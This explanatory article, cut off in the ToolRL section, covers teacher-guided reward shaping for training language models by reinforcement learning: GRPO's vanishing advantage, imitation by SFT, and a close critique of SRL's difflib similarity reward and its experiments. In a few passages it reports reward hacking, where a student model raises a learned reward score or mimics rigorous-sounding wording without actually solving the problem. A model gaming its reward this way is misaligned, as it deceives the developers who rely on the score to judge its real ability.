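# Teacher-guided reward shaping: scoring a language model's actions against a reference trajectory in reinforcement learning

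## Outcome rewards, imitation, and scoring a student against a teacher

Teacher-guided reward shaping is a way of training a language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the answer is right. Teacher-guided methods add a score for how closely an attempt resembles a stronger model's attempt at the same task, and some drop the right-or-wrong score. The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model being trained is called the student.

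Most published experiments use small students, with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Students of that size often fail a hard task so consistently that a right-or-wrong score gives them nothing to learn from. It is unclear whether the results carry over to models a hundred times larger.

### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy picks the next action given the current state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to language models. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then one token is drawn at random according to those probabilities and added to the end of the text to form the new state. The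 episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. If the model uses tools, their output also enters the text, even though the model does not choose it.

A shop's AI assistant might have two tools, a price list and a calculator. A user asks what three lamps and two chairs cost with 20% tax. In a good attempt, the model works out that it needs both prices, looks up the lamp (40) and then the chair (75), sends (3 × 40 + 2 × 75) × 1.2 to the calculator, gets back 324 and gives that as its answer. The full record of the attempt is called a trajectory. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) represents a tool-use trajectory as a series of triples, each with some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output, followed by the final answer.

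This trajectory is a reference trajectory if the teacher wrote it and it was stored for later comparison. A rollout is a trajectory that the student samples during training. Because the sampling is random, eight rollouts on one prompt usually differ. For example, the student might leave out the tax in one rollout and answer 270, and in another answer 300 without opening the price list.

### Outcome rewards and the vanishing advantage

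An outcome reward for the shop question is 1 if the answer is 324 and 0 otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on rewards like this. The method kept the existing setup for training on human preferences but replaced the reward model, a neural network that predicts how much people would like an answer, with a program that checks the answer.

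The best-known success with outcome rewards came from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Their program checked final answers in mathematics against the known ones and ran code against test cases. It also rewarded the student for putting its reasoning between the right tags. They did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen students in large-scale training raise the learned score without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. Trained this way without demonstrations, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. However, its base model had 671 billion parameters and could already solve some of the problems before training.

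Guo and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as does most of the work on teacher-guided rewards. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts on the same task, scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and gives rollout $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Training raises the probability of the tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, by more when the advantage is larger. The full algorithm also caps the size of each update and usually penalises the student for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

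Suppose two of eight rollouts reach 324. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Some programs divide by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. With either convention, each success gets a stronger push than each failure because successes are rarer in this group.

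If none of the eight rollouts reaches 324, every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0. Implementations keep the denominator above a small positive number to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is exactly 0. The student learns nothing from the task. Eight correct rollouts would have the same effect, but that matters less because a student that gets a task right all eight times has little left to learn from it.

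The failures in such a group can differ. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents eight failed rollouts on one problem by a model that could run code in an interpreter. Four used up their 8,192 tokens without calling the interpreter. A fifth ran out of tokens after a single failed call. The other three kept running code until they hit the limit of eight turns, and settled on an algorithm with an identifiable mistake. A human marker would have given different feedback on each attempt, but all eight received an outcome reward of 0, so GRPO's gradient on that problem (the direction in which training would move the student's parameters) was zero.

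If the $G$ attempts in a group are independent, they all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the student's chance of solving the task in one attempt. For groups of sixteen, *I-SDPO* (2026) puts this probability at about 18.5% when $p$ is 0.1 and 2.8% when $p$ is 0.2. With groups of eight and a $p$ of 0.01, about 92% of groups fail completely. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups provide no gradient, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight. At the worst point of training in that work, 85% of groups provided none.

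Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analyzed the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with groups of eight rollouts. The rewards were identical in 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps, and that share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. These steps are not all failures, because the count includes groups in which every rollout was right, and an improving student should produce more of those.

 

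Larger groups would help, but they need proportionally more computing. The common remedy, which needs less, is to discard groups with no spread in reward and sample others until the batch is full. This keeps training efficient but drops the hardest problems, which are often the ones the developers wanted the student to learn. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls these problems the dead zone. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems when allowed sixteen attempts at each.

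Outcome rewards have a second weakness, even in groups with some successes. Since all the tokens of a rollout share one advantage, training penalizes the good steps in a failed attempt along with the bad ones. Yu and colleagues had a language model split solutions to 500 MATH problems into steps and judge each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In the failed solutions, 51.5% of the steps were correct, and GRPO would have penalized all of them. In the successful solutions, 6.6% of the steps were wrong and would have been reinforced. The judge surely made some mistakes, but it would take a great many to account for the 51.5%.

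A sparse reward arrives once, at the end, and only as pass or fail. A dense reward gives information at many steps, or at least distinguishes degrees of failure. In the shop example, a dense reward could rank the rollout that forgot the tax above the one that guessed, but such rankings are hard to obtain. People can label the individual steps of a solution, but that is slow and expensive, and the student can learn to exploit flaws in a model trained on their labels. A teacher's trajectory costs much less and already contains one worked route to the answer.

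### Imitating the teacher directly

The obvious thing to do with a teacher's trajectory is to train the student to reproduce it. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's text $y$, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token $y_t$ after the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens. The student never has to succeed at the task for this to work, so the vanishing advantage does not arise. But the loss has no term for getting the answer right. The wording of "First I need the price of a lamp" counts token by token, just as the call to the price list does, and a student that would have opened with "Let me check the list" pays for the difference.

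The standard complaint about imitation is that the student picks up the style of the teacher's work without the ability behind it. The classic statement of this is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's outputs. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised, but the same broad imitation data brought no improvement over the base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving. Fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers to one style of factual question, however, raised accuracy on that style considerably.

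A student can copy its teacher's style very closely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter student backtracked in all of its reasoning traces before training, at a rate of 11.9 times per thousand tokens. The rate in the teacher's 40,000 traces was 0.23, and after SFT the student's rate fell to 0.27. Nobody had decided that backtracking was bad for chemistry. The teacher may have backtracked so rarely because it had seen the answers while writing, or because its instructions asked for a concise trace.

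Researchers disagree about whether SFT can teach more than style. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared the two methods on tasks whose rules or images changed between training and testing, and its title became one side's slogan. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that fitting long reasoning traces forces a model to learn the mechanics of solving problems, although their survey also lists overfitting and limited generalisation as known faults of the method.

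Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where they varied the conditions. They trained a 14-billion-parameter base model on 20,480 mathematics traces with verified answers. After one pass through the data, gains outside mathematics were small or negative, consistent with the slogan. After eight passes, the model's score on a test of graduate-level science, which the training data did not cover, had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. Even training on traces from a toy arithmetic game raised its AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, which is hard to explain by copied phrasing. Weaker models trained on the same data improved little or got worse, including at mathematics, and tended to write longer responses.

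So the complaint applies most to weak students, which are the ones people build teacher-guided rewards for. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model performed worse after SFT on 1,000 difficult problems than it had before.

SFT is still needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that needed a round of SFT before its outputs were well-formed enough for reinforcement learning to grade, and *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* likewise found SFT necessary to stabilise the output format. *What Broke & Why* also argues that a student trained purely by imitation can at best equal the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, provided that the reward does not impose one.

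### The alignment reward

Teacher-guided methods keep the trial and error of reinforcement learning and use the teacher's trajectory to score it. In general form,

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \, m(\tau, \tau^{\text{ref}})$$

where $\tau$ is the student's rollout, $\tau^{\text{ref}}$ the reference trajectory, $m$ a measure of how well they match, and $\lambda$ the weight on the match. The second term is the alignment reward. The name refers to agreement with the reference and has nothing to do with human values.

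For the eight failed rollouts on the shop question, let $m$ be the share of the teacher's three tool calls that the student also made. Suppose two rollouts looked up both prices but forgot the tax, so each scores 2/3, and the other six guessed and score 0. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the rewards are 0.2 for the two rollouts and 0 for the six. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.0866, which gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, so training on this group now reinforces looking up prices.

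These advantages are also identical to those from the group with two correct answers. The weight cancels because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which here comes entirely from the match, so setting $\lambda$ to 0.03 would give the same advantages. A small weight therefore does little to prevent over-imitation on hard tasks. When every rollout fails, resemblance to the teacher determines the whole update, and a small $\lambda$ does not shrink it. The weight still matters in versions of GRPO that skip the division, such as the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal*. They would give advantages of 0.15 and −0.05 here, compared with 0.75 and −0.25 for the group with two correct answers.

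Once some rollouts succeed, the weight $\lambda$ matters under either version. If $m$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is above 1, a wrong answer that follows the teacher perfectly scores higher than a right answer that the student reached by its own route.

Strictly, reward shaping means adding a term like this to the task's own reward to speed up learning. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but a plain bonus for resembling a teacher has no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues warn that every added term gives the student something else to exploit, and that a reward for rigorous-looking reasoning can produce the transition words of a rigorous argument without the rigour. Some methods grouped under the same heading remove the outcome term and train only on the match with the teacher, so they are not reward shaping in the strict sense.

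The idea is older than its use in language models. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to perform kicks, spins and backflips from motion-capture clips. The reward at each step was a weighted sum of an imitation term and a task term. The imitation term compared the character's joint angles, joint velocities, hand and foot positions and centre of mass with the clip, and the task term covered goals such as hitting a target with a thrown ball. Many episodes began partway through the clip, so a character could practise landing a backflip before it was able to take off. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gave its agent, AlphaStar, a reward for winning and "pseudo-rewards" for following a human player's build order, the order in which the player constructs buildings and trains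 units. These pseudo-rewards depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. They were meant to keep the agent trying the range of strategies that people use.

### What a method has to decide

The designer first chooses what to compare. Deng and colleagues compare the text of the student's step with that of the teacher's, while Choi and colleagues compare which tools the two called. Other methods compare the structure of the reasoning, such as which subproblems the student took up and in what order, or use the probabilities the teacher assigns to individual tokens. This choice determines what the student can vary without lowering its score. Comparing only tool calls lets it reason in any words, whereas comparing text penalizes a correct step in unfamiliar phrasing.

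Tests that compare a student's tool calls with the teacher's also vary in strictness. A student that looks up the chair before the lamp has done nothing wrong, but it fails a test that requires the same calls in the same order. It passes a test that requires only the same set of tools. Looser tests give credit to more valid routes, but also to more bad work. For example, a rollout that passes nonsense arguments to the price list and the calculator has still used the right set of tools. Partial credit also matters in GRPO, because if the match is all-or-nothing and no rollout achieves it, all eight rewards are zero and the advantage vanishes again.

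The methods also differ in whose states the student acts in. Deng and colleagues give the student the problem and the teacher's solution up to some step, and ask for the next step. The teacher's next step is then always a sensible comparison, but the student practises only on situations that a competent model reached. At test time it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. This mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, also affects SFT. Choi and colleagues let the student run the whole task by itself and score the finished rollout, so it encounters its own mistakes, but the reference may no longer fit. If the price list returns an error for "lamp" and the student tries "table lamp", a stored trajectory in which the first lookup worked has no call to match the second attempt. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the teacher score every token the student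 writes, which requires running the teacher throughout training.

Finally, methods differ in whether they keep the outcome reward. Choi and colleagues add together rewards for matching the reference trajectory, reaching the correct answer, and making tool calls that run without error. Deng and colleagues train on similarity alone and apply outcome rewards, if at all, in a separate later stage. Both groups keep only reference trajectories that end in a correct answer. In Deng and colleagues' first stage, correctness affects training only through this filter, so a student gets a lower score if it finds a valid solution that is shorter than the teacher's.

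## Supervised Reinforcement Learning: rewarding text similarity to an expert's next step

Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) cuts a teacher's solution into steps, asks the student to write the next step, and rewards it for how much text its step shares with the teacher's. Deng and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, released the method in October 2025. They built it for problems that the student almost never solves. At the ICLR conference in 2026, they claimed that SRL lets small models learn problems that neither SFT nor RLVR could teach them. Their mathematics results show that SRL is much better than SFT for a weak student, but there is much less evidence that it beats RLVR.

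### From one solution to several prompts

SRL turns a teacher's solution of N steps into N − 1 training prompts. Prompt k contains the problem and the teacher's steps before step k, and the student has to write step k. Suppose the problem is to solve 3x − 7 = 29, and the teacher's three steps are "3x = 36", "x = 12", and a closing line that states the answer. The first prompt is the problem alone, and its target is "3x = 36". The second prompt adds "3x = 36" to the problem, and its target is "x = 12".

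In Deng and colleagues' numbering, the prompts end at step N − 1, so the last step is never a target. A student can therefore complete SRL without ever being rewarded for a final answer.

Each prompt is a separate episode that starts from the teacher's earlier steps. The instructions ask the student to think first, inside a pair of tags, and to "be as casual and as long as you want". The student then writes a single step. The reward depends only on that step, so the student is free to reason in its own way. Training still changes the reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Reasoning that tends to precede high-scoring steps becomes more likely, whether or not it supports them.

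The mathematics references came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning and solutions by DeepSeek-R1. According to the main text, Deng and colleagues split R1's solutions at their numbered steps and discarded those without them. According to an appendix, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also rewrote each solution as a numbered list. Each item has a short imperative title, such as "Isolate x", with the equations underneath. A student trained on these lists is therefore rewarded for producing text similar to Gemini's wording of R1's solution.

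Deng and colleagues report in a footnote that performance improved further when the prompt included the title of the step the student was about to write. In the example, that title could be "Divide both sides by 3". The teacher has then already chosen the move, and the student only has to carry out the division. Choosing the move is often most of the difficulty in a competition problem, and the student has no titles at test time. The footnote gives no figures, so we don't know how much the titles helped.

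### The similarity score

The reward uses SequenceMatcher, a text-comparison tool in difflib, which is part of Python's standard library. For a student's step and a reference step, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2M}{T} & \text{if the output follows the required format} \\[2mm] -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the combined length of the two steps and $M$ is the length of the text that matches. To find $M$, the program looks for the longest unbroken run of characters that both steps contain. It then searches for the longest shared run to the left of that block, does the same to the right, and continues until nothing more matches. $M$ is the total length of all the runs. The score is 1 for identical steps and 0 for steps with nothing in common. This reward was not new: researchers had already used the same function, with the same −1, to score a model's code patches against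 the patches that software projects accepted.

If the reference is "x = 12", a student that writes "x = 13" shares the run "x = 1", which is five characters counting the spaces. Both steps are six characters long, so the score is 2 × 5 / 12, or 0.83. A student that writes the equivalent equation "12 = x" scores 0.50. The longest shared run is the equals sign with a space on each side, and the program finds no further matches when it compares "12" with "x" on the left and "x" with "12" on the right, so $M$ is 3.

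Other answers to the same prompt work out as follows.

| Student's step | Correct? | M | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 12 | yes | 6 | 12 | 1.00 |
| x = -12 | no | 6 | 13 | 0.92 |
| x = 13 | no | 5 | 12 | 0.83 |
| x=12 | yes | 4 | 10 | 0.80 |
| x = 36/3 | yes | 4 | 14 | 0.57 |
| 12 = x | yes | 3 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Dividing by 3 gives x = 12 | yes | 6 | 32 | 0.38 |

Leaving out the spaces lowers the score more than getting the number wrong. The step that includes an explanation scores lowest, because every extra character adds to $T$ and none adds to $M$. In *difflib*, the module's official documentation, Peters gives the rule of thumb that a ratio above 0.6 means a close match. By that rule, both wrong answers are close matches, but only two of the five right ones are.

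If four of eight rollouts write "x = 13" and the other four write "12 = x", the mean score is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.17. GRPO then gives the wrong rollouts an advantage of 1 and the right ones an advantage of −1, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

In SRL's defence, a step that reproduces the reference exactly always gets the highest possible score, and the reference comes from a solution with a correct answer. Over thousands of prompts, steps that use the right quantities and operations will probably also share more characters with the reference on average. But the ranking of imperfect steps matters most on hard problems, where no rollout matches the reference, and there the score mixes mathematical closeness with similarity of notation. The problem is worse for longer steps, since a 150-character step with one wrong digit still scores about 0.99.

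### Long steps and difflib's default settings

SequenceMatcher also has a default setting that changes the score for longer texts. If the second sequence has at least 200 items, the program labels any item whose repeats make up more than 1% of that sequence "popular" and ignores it when searching for matches. When the items are characters, any character that occurs four or more times in a 200-character step is popular. In ordinary English, that includes the space and most of the common letters.

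Reedy (2010), in *Issue 2986*, a message to Python's developers, gave an extreme example of this problem. A string of one "x" and 199 "y"s, compared with a string of 199 "y"s, correctly gets a ratio of 0.9975. Adding one more "y" to the second string brings it to 200 characters, which makes "y" popular and drops the ratio to 0. Real steps are unlikely to score 0 because they contain some rare characters, such as capital letters or brackets, and the program can start a match on one of those and extend it over the common characters on either side. However, a shared phrase that consists only of common letters can still earn nothing.

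Tim Peters, who wrote difflib, explained in the same thread that he had added the rule to speed up comparisons between files of computer code. In those comparisons the items are whole lines, and one user's files had hundreds of lines containing only a bracket. He agreed that the rule "makes no sense at all" for small alphabets. Reedy suggested exempting sequences with fewer than about 100 distinct items, which would have covered ordinary typed text. Python's developers instead added a switch called autojunk and left it on by default. Another revision of the documentation, kept in the Chromium browser project's files, advises users to consider turning the rule off, depending on their data.

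Deng and colleagues name the function but don't give its settings. If they passed in plain strings and kept the defaults, the rule applied to any step of 200 characters or more, a length that two or three lines of working can easily reach.

The order of the two strings also matters. In Peters's example, "tide" and "diet" score 0.25 in one order and 0.50 in the other. SRL's formula puts the student's step first and the reference second. If the code does the same, the reference's length determines whether the rule applies, so it applies to all eight rollouts on a prompt or to none of them. If the code reverses the order, a student could raise its score by keeping its steps under 200 characters. Anyone who reimplements the method can turn the rule off by setting autojunk to False.

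### Dropping prompts with little spread

SRL samples eight rollouts per prompt and discards the prompt if the standard deviation of their rewards is below a small threshold. This adapts the usual RLVR filter to a reward with many possible values.

Deng and colleagues say the discarded prompts give a weak learning signal, but under their advantage formula this is true only if the rewards are exactly equal. Suppose four rollouts score 0.83 and four score 0.84, perhaps because of a comma. The standard deviation is 0.005, and the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as for four right and four wrong answers under an outcome reward. The update is therefore at full strength, and its direction depends on the comma. A text-similarity reward will produce many groups like this because two rollouts rarely have exactly the same wording. The filter removes these groups.

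It does not remove groups whose reward spread comes from formatting errors. If seven rollouts score 0.80 and one is malformed, the standard deviation is about 0.6. The seven each get an advantage of 0.38, and the malformed one gets −2.65. The student learns only to use the tags correctly, not how to solve the problem. This is presumably useful at first, and such groups should become rarer as the student stops making formatting errors.

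### The mathematics experiment

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on the s1K-1.1 problems. They held out 60 questions, trained each version for up to 30 passes through the data, and kept the checkpoint that did best on the held-out questions.

They tested on the American competitions AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, and on Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level questions. Each competition has two scores, one from a single attempt per question with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token, and one averaged over 32 sampled attempts. Minerva Math has only a greedy score. The overall average is the mean of all seven scores, but the table omits the greedy competition scores to save space.

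| Training | Overall average | AMC 2023, 32 samples | AIME 2024, 32 samples | AIME 2025, 32 samples | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 24.6 | 49.3 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 34.9 |
| SFT on full reasoning | 16.6 | 26.8 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 20.2 |
| RLVR | 24.5 | 52.0 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 33.8 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 7.1 | 36.4 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3 | 52.1 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 36.4 |

The gap between SRL and SFT is large and appears on every test. Without the long reasoning, R1's solutions are close to the text SRL uses as its targets, and SFT on them averaged 16.3. The student got much worse when it learned to copy the solutions token by token, but not when it was rewarded for approximating them one step at a time. Running RLVR after this SFT raised the average only to 17.4. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

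RLVR left the average where it was, as the vanishing advantage would predict for questions this hard.

SRL's advantage over RLVR is much smaller, and most of it comes from four questions. With greedy decoding, SRL solved five AIME 2024 questions to RLVR's three, four AIME 2025 questions to RLVR's three, and one more AMC 2023 question. Each year's AIME has 30 questions across two papers, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to a greedy score. On AMC 2023, which has 40 questions, it adds 2.5. SRL leads by 16.4 points summed over the seven scores, and these four questions account for 12.5 of them.

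The 32-sample averages depend less on luck than single attempts do. On these averages, SRL beats RLVR by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 but trails it by 0.5 on AMC 2023 and 0.3 on AIME 2025. The mean of the three is 23.9 for SRL and 23.5 for RLVR. Following SRL with RLVR raises the mean to 24.7, a more convincing but still small lead. On Minerva Math, SRL scores 2.6 points higher than RLVR, a difference of seven questions out of 272. The published tables don't show how much scores vary between training runs, and that variation could matter for differences this small.

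SRL's row also contains a mistake. Its seven scores (51.5, 50.0, 13.2, 16.7, 7.1, 13.3 and 36.4) average 26.9, but the table reports 27.6. The averages in the other rows are correct. The error could be in the greedy AMC score, since 55.0 instead of 50.0 would give exactly 27.6. But another table in the paper bolds a competing method's 52.5 as the best AMC result, which suggests that 50.0 is right and the average is wrong. If so, SRL gains 2.3 points over the base model instead of the reported 3.0.

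The training budgets were not equal either. One pass through the data gives RLVR one prompt per problem but gives SRL one for nearly every step. SRL also used batches of 512 prompts, while RLVR used 128, which Deng and colleagues chose because so many RLVR groups failed the filter. An SRL rollout takes less compute because it ends after one step, but the SRL student probably still had several times as many scored attempts, which could explain some of its small lead.

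### Which part of SRL does the work

SRL differs from RLVR in its reward, its filter and its starting points. Deng and colleagues ran some comparisons that help separate the effects of these differences.

Without the filter, SRL averaged 24.7, practically the same as the base model. Its 32-sample score on AMC 2023 was 48.5, slightly below the base model's 49.3. In this experiment, the similarity reward barely improved the model until the filter removed the groups with little spread, as one would expect if the responses in many of those groups differed only in wording. This does not show that outcome rewards are better, because the RLVR baseline had a filter of its own.

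In another version, the student wrote a complete solution and was rewarded for its similarity to the teacher's. This version averaged 25.9. Deng and colleagues conclude that step-by-step guidance makes the similarity reward effective. They may be right, but the two versions also differ in other ways. The student that wrote whole solutions never had any of the teacher's steps to build on. Whole solutions also nearly always exceed 200 characters, so with difflib's default settings, the rule about popular characters would have distorted most of their scores but far fewer of the single-step scores. This distortion may explain some of the difference in results.

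The comparison with reverse-curriculum training, or R3, is the most informative about the reward. R3, published by Xi, Chen and colleagues in 2024, starts the student near the end of a correct solution and moves the starting point back towards the bare problem as training goes on. The student finishes the solution by itself and earns a reward only for a correct answer. In the equation example, R3 would first supply "3x = 36" and then reward any route to 12.

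R3 and SRL therefore both give the student the teacher's partial solutions, but only SRL rewards similarity to the teacher's text. R3 averaged 26.6 in Deng and colleagues' comparison, 2.1 points above RLVR. SRL is 1.0 point above R3 by the printed average and 0.3 by the recomputed one. On these figures, most of SRL's gain over RLVR can be obtained by starting from the teacher's partial solutions and checking the answer. The similarity reward may add something, but tests with 30 and 40 questions are too small to establish such a small difference.

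The similarity reward is still useful because R3 works only if the student can reach the right answer from some point in the solution and a program can check that answer, while SRL has neither requirement. Training with SRL before RLVR also gave the best average in the paper, 1.7 points above R3. Using the teacher's signal first and dropping it later may well work better than relying on it throughout.

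Deng and colleagues also argue that SRL changes how the student reasons. They describe students that plan ahead, add more reasoning partway through a solution and check their answers, especially after the RLVR stage. The SRL student's solutions were about as long as the base model's, so longer answers do not explain the gains. Deng and colleagues support their claim about the new habits with a handful of examples and do not count how often each habit occurs. In one example, the student correctly answers that the constellation Leo does not lie along the Milky Way, then "double-checks" by recalling the same facts again, which would not have caught an error.

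SRL lets a weaker student begin to learn from a problem, but the student still needs some initial ability. According to the paper, it must follow instructions well enough at the start to produce sensible, correctly formatted steps, and some of its attempts must earn good rewards.

### The software experiment

For software tasks, Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 5,000 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed bugs in real code. Each trajectory ended in a patch verified as correct. Each step has some explanation followed by a command, such as a file search. SRL scores only the command, and the prompt includes the two previous commands with their outputs. The trajectories yielded about 134,000 training prompts, or about 27 per trajectory.

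The benchmark was SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. In one setting, the model received the files that needed changing and only had to write the patch. In the end-to-end setting, it also had to find the files. The SFT baseline was SWE-Gym-7B, an existing model built from the same base model.

| Model | Files given | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| SWE-Gym-7B (SFT) | 8.4% | 4.2% |
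| SRL | 14.8% | 8.6% |

With the files given, the SRL model solved 74 of the 500 problems, SWE-Gym-7B solved 42 and the base model solved 29. End to end, they solved 43, 21 and 16 respectively, so the SRL model still failed on more than 90% of the problems. The differences between the models are many times larger than those in the mathematics experiment, which amounted to a handful of competition questions, and training on the Claude trajectories with SRL almost certainly improved the model.

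The experiment does not show whether SRL is better than SFT. Deng and colleagues call the comparison with SWE-Gym-7B direct and fair because both models share a base. But SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, before Claude 3.7 Sonnet existed, so it learned from other teachers' trajectories. Better demonstrations could account for some or all of the gap. The results lack a baseline trained with SFT on the same 5,000 trajectories, which would take little compute to run alongside SRL. They also lack an RLVR baseline. Deng and colleagues explain that running and checking patches is slow, which makes such training hard in this setting. This is a fair reason for the omission and one of the better arguments for a reward that only compares text.

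### Related results from 2026

Several later papers test similar rewards on other tasks. *DeepTool* (2026) uses a closely related construction. It splits an expert's tool-use trajectory into steps, gives the student the expert's history at each step, and scores the student's action without constraining its reasoning.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared a similarity reward with several others on easy, medium and hard programming problems. On the easy problems, similarity produced the best score of any single reward on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. On the hard problems, the best single reward was static checking, which examines code without running it. Static checking scored 67.1 on HumanEval against 53.9 for the baseline, but only 15.5 against 14.9 on the harder LiveCodeBench. These results raise a concern for SRL, which is meant to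 help with hard problems. They may not carry over, because SRL supplies the teacher's earlier steps, which makes each target easier to reach. Still, they suggest that a dense reward can be the wrong choice for hard problems, where density matters most.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) rejects raw similarity as a reward for long tasks. Agents repeat themselves a great deal: they look at the same screen again, retry a failed command, or use the same phrase for every move. Many of those steps closely resemble something in the reference without bringing the task any nearer to completion. The method compares each step of a failed rollout with the reference steps, using a trained model that gives a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. A step earns credit only if $s$ is above a threshold and the matching reference step comes later than every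 reference step already credited. The credit is

$$\frac{\max(0,\, s - b)}{1 - b}$$

where $b$ is a fixed base level. With $b$ at 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.6. If the reference opens a drawer, takes a key and unlocks a door, an agent that opens the drawer four times gets credit once.

SRL avoids most of this problem in mathematics because each prompt has a single target, so the same reward can't be collected twice. Its software trajectories could include many routine commands, but the filter should help by dropping prompts on which every rollout writes the same obvious command. A trained model would probably also score "12 = x" and "x = 12" as equivalent. It may not separate "x = 12" from "x = 13" any better than difflib does, since the two statements are about the same thing and differ in one digit.

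The most direct challenge to ranking SRL above SFT is *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), which trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to use chemistry tools, either by SFT on reference tool calls or by reinforcement learning with a reward for matching those calls. SFT alone did better on all three models. On a measure of how well the tools matched the reference, it led by 1.43 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and 8.96 for Qwen3-4B. In the share of 200 questions passed, it led by 5.5, 7.0 and 8.5 points, respectively.

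The paper explains the tool scores by noting that SFT learns from every token of the reference, whereas reinforcement learning uses only one number per rollout to summarise the match. The same argument should apply to SRL, yet SFT did serious harm in Deng and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is the training material. Tool calls are short and have a fixed form, so copying them exactly is close to what the task requires. R1's solutions to competition problems are long, and a 7-billion-parameter student can easily learn their form without learning the mathematics.

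The lead in questions passed has another cause. The SFT examples ended in complete answers, but the matching reward scored only the tool calls, so the student didn't practice reporting a result during reinforcement learning. SRL has the same gap because its prompts leave out the closing step. The RLVR stage can fill this gap because its reward depends on the final answer.

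## ToolRL and STAR: partial credit for each tool call

A text-similarity reward penalizes a student for writing "12 = x" where the teacher wrote "x = 12". Tool calls mostly avoid this problem because they have a fixed form: a tool name, parameter names, and a value for each parameter. The student usually writes the call in JSON, a standard format for structured data, so a program can compare the parts one by one and ignore spacing and order. The tool name must come from a list in the prompt, and many values are numbers or codes. Since each part can be right or wrong separately, the program can also give partial credit.

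### ToolRL's reward

The reward in *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) is the sum of a format term and a correctness term, and ranges from −3 to 4. The format term is 1 if the output has the same fields as the reference in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The possible fields are the reasoning, the tool calls and the reply to the user, so a student that calls a tool where the reference only replies also loses the format point.

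The correctness term compares the student's calls $P$ with the reference calls $G$. It has three parts:

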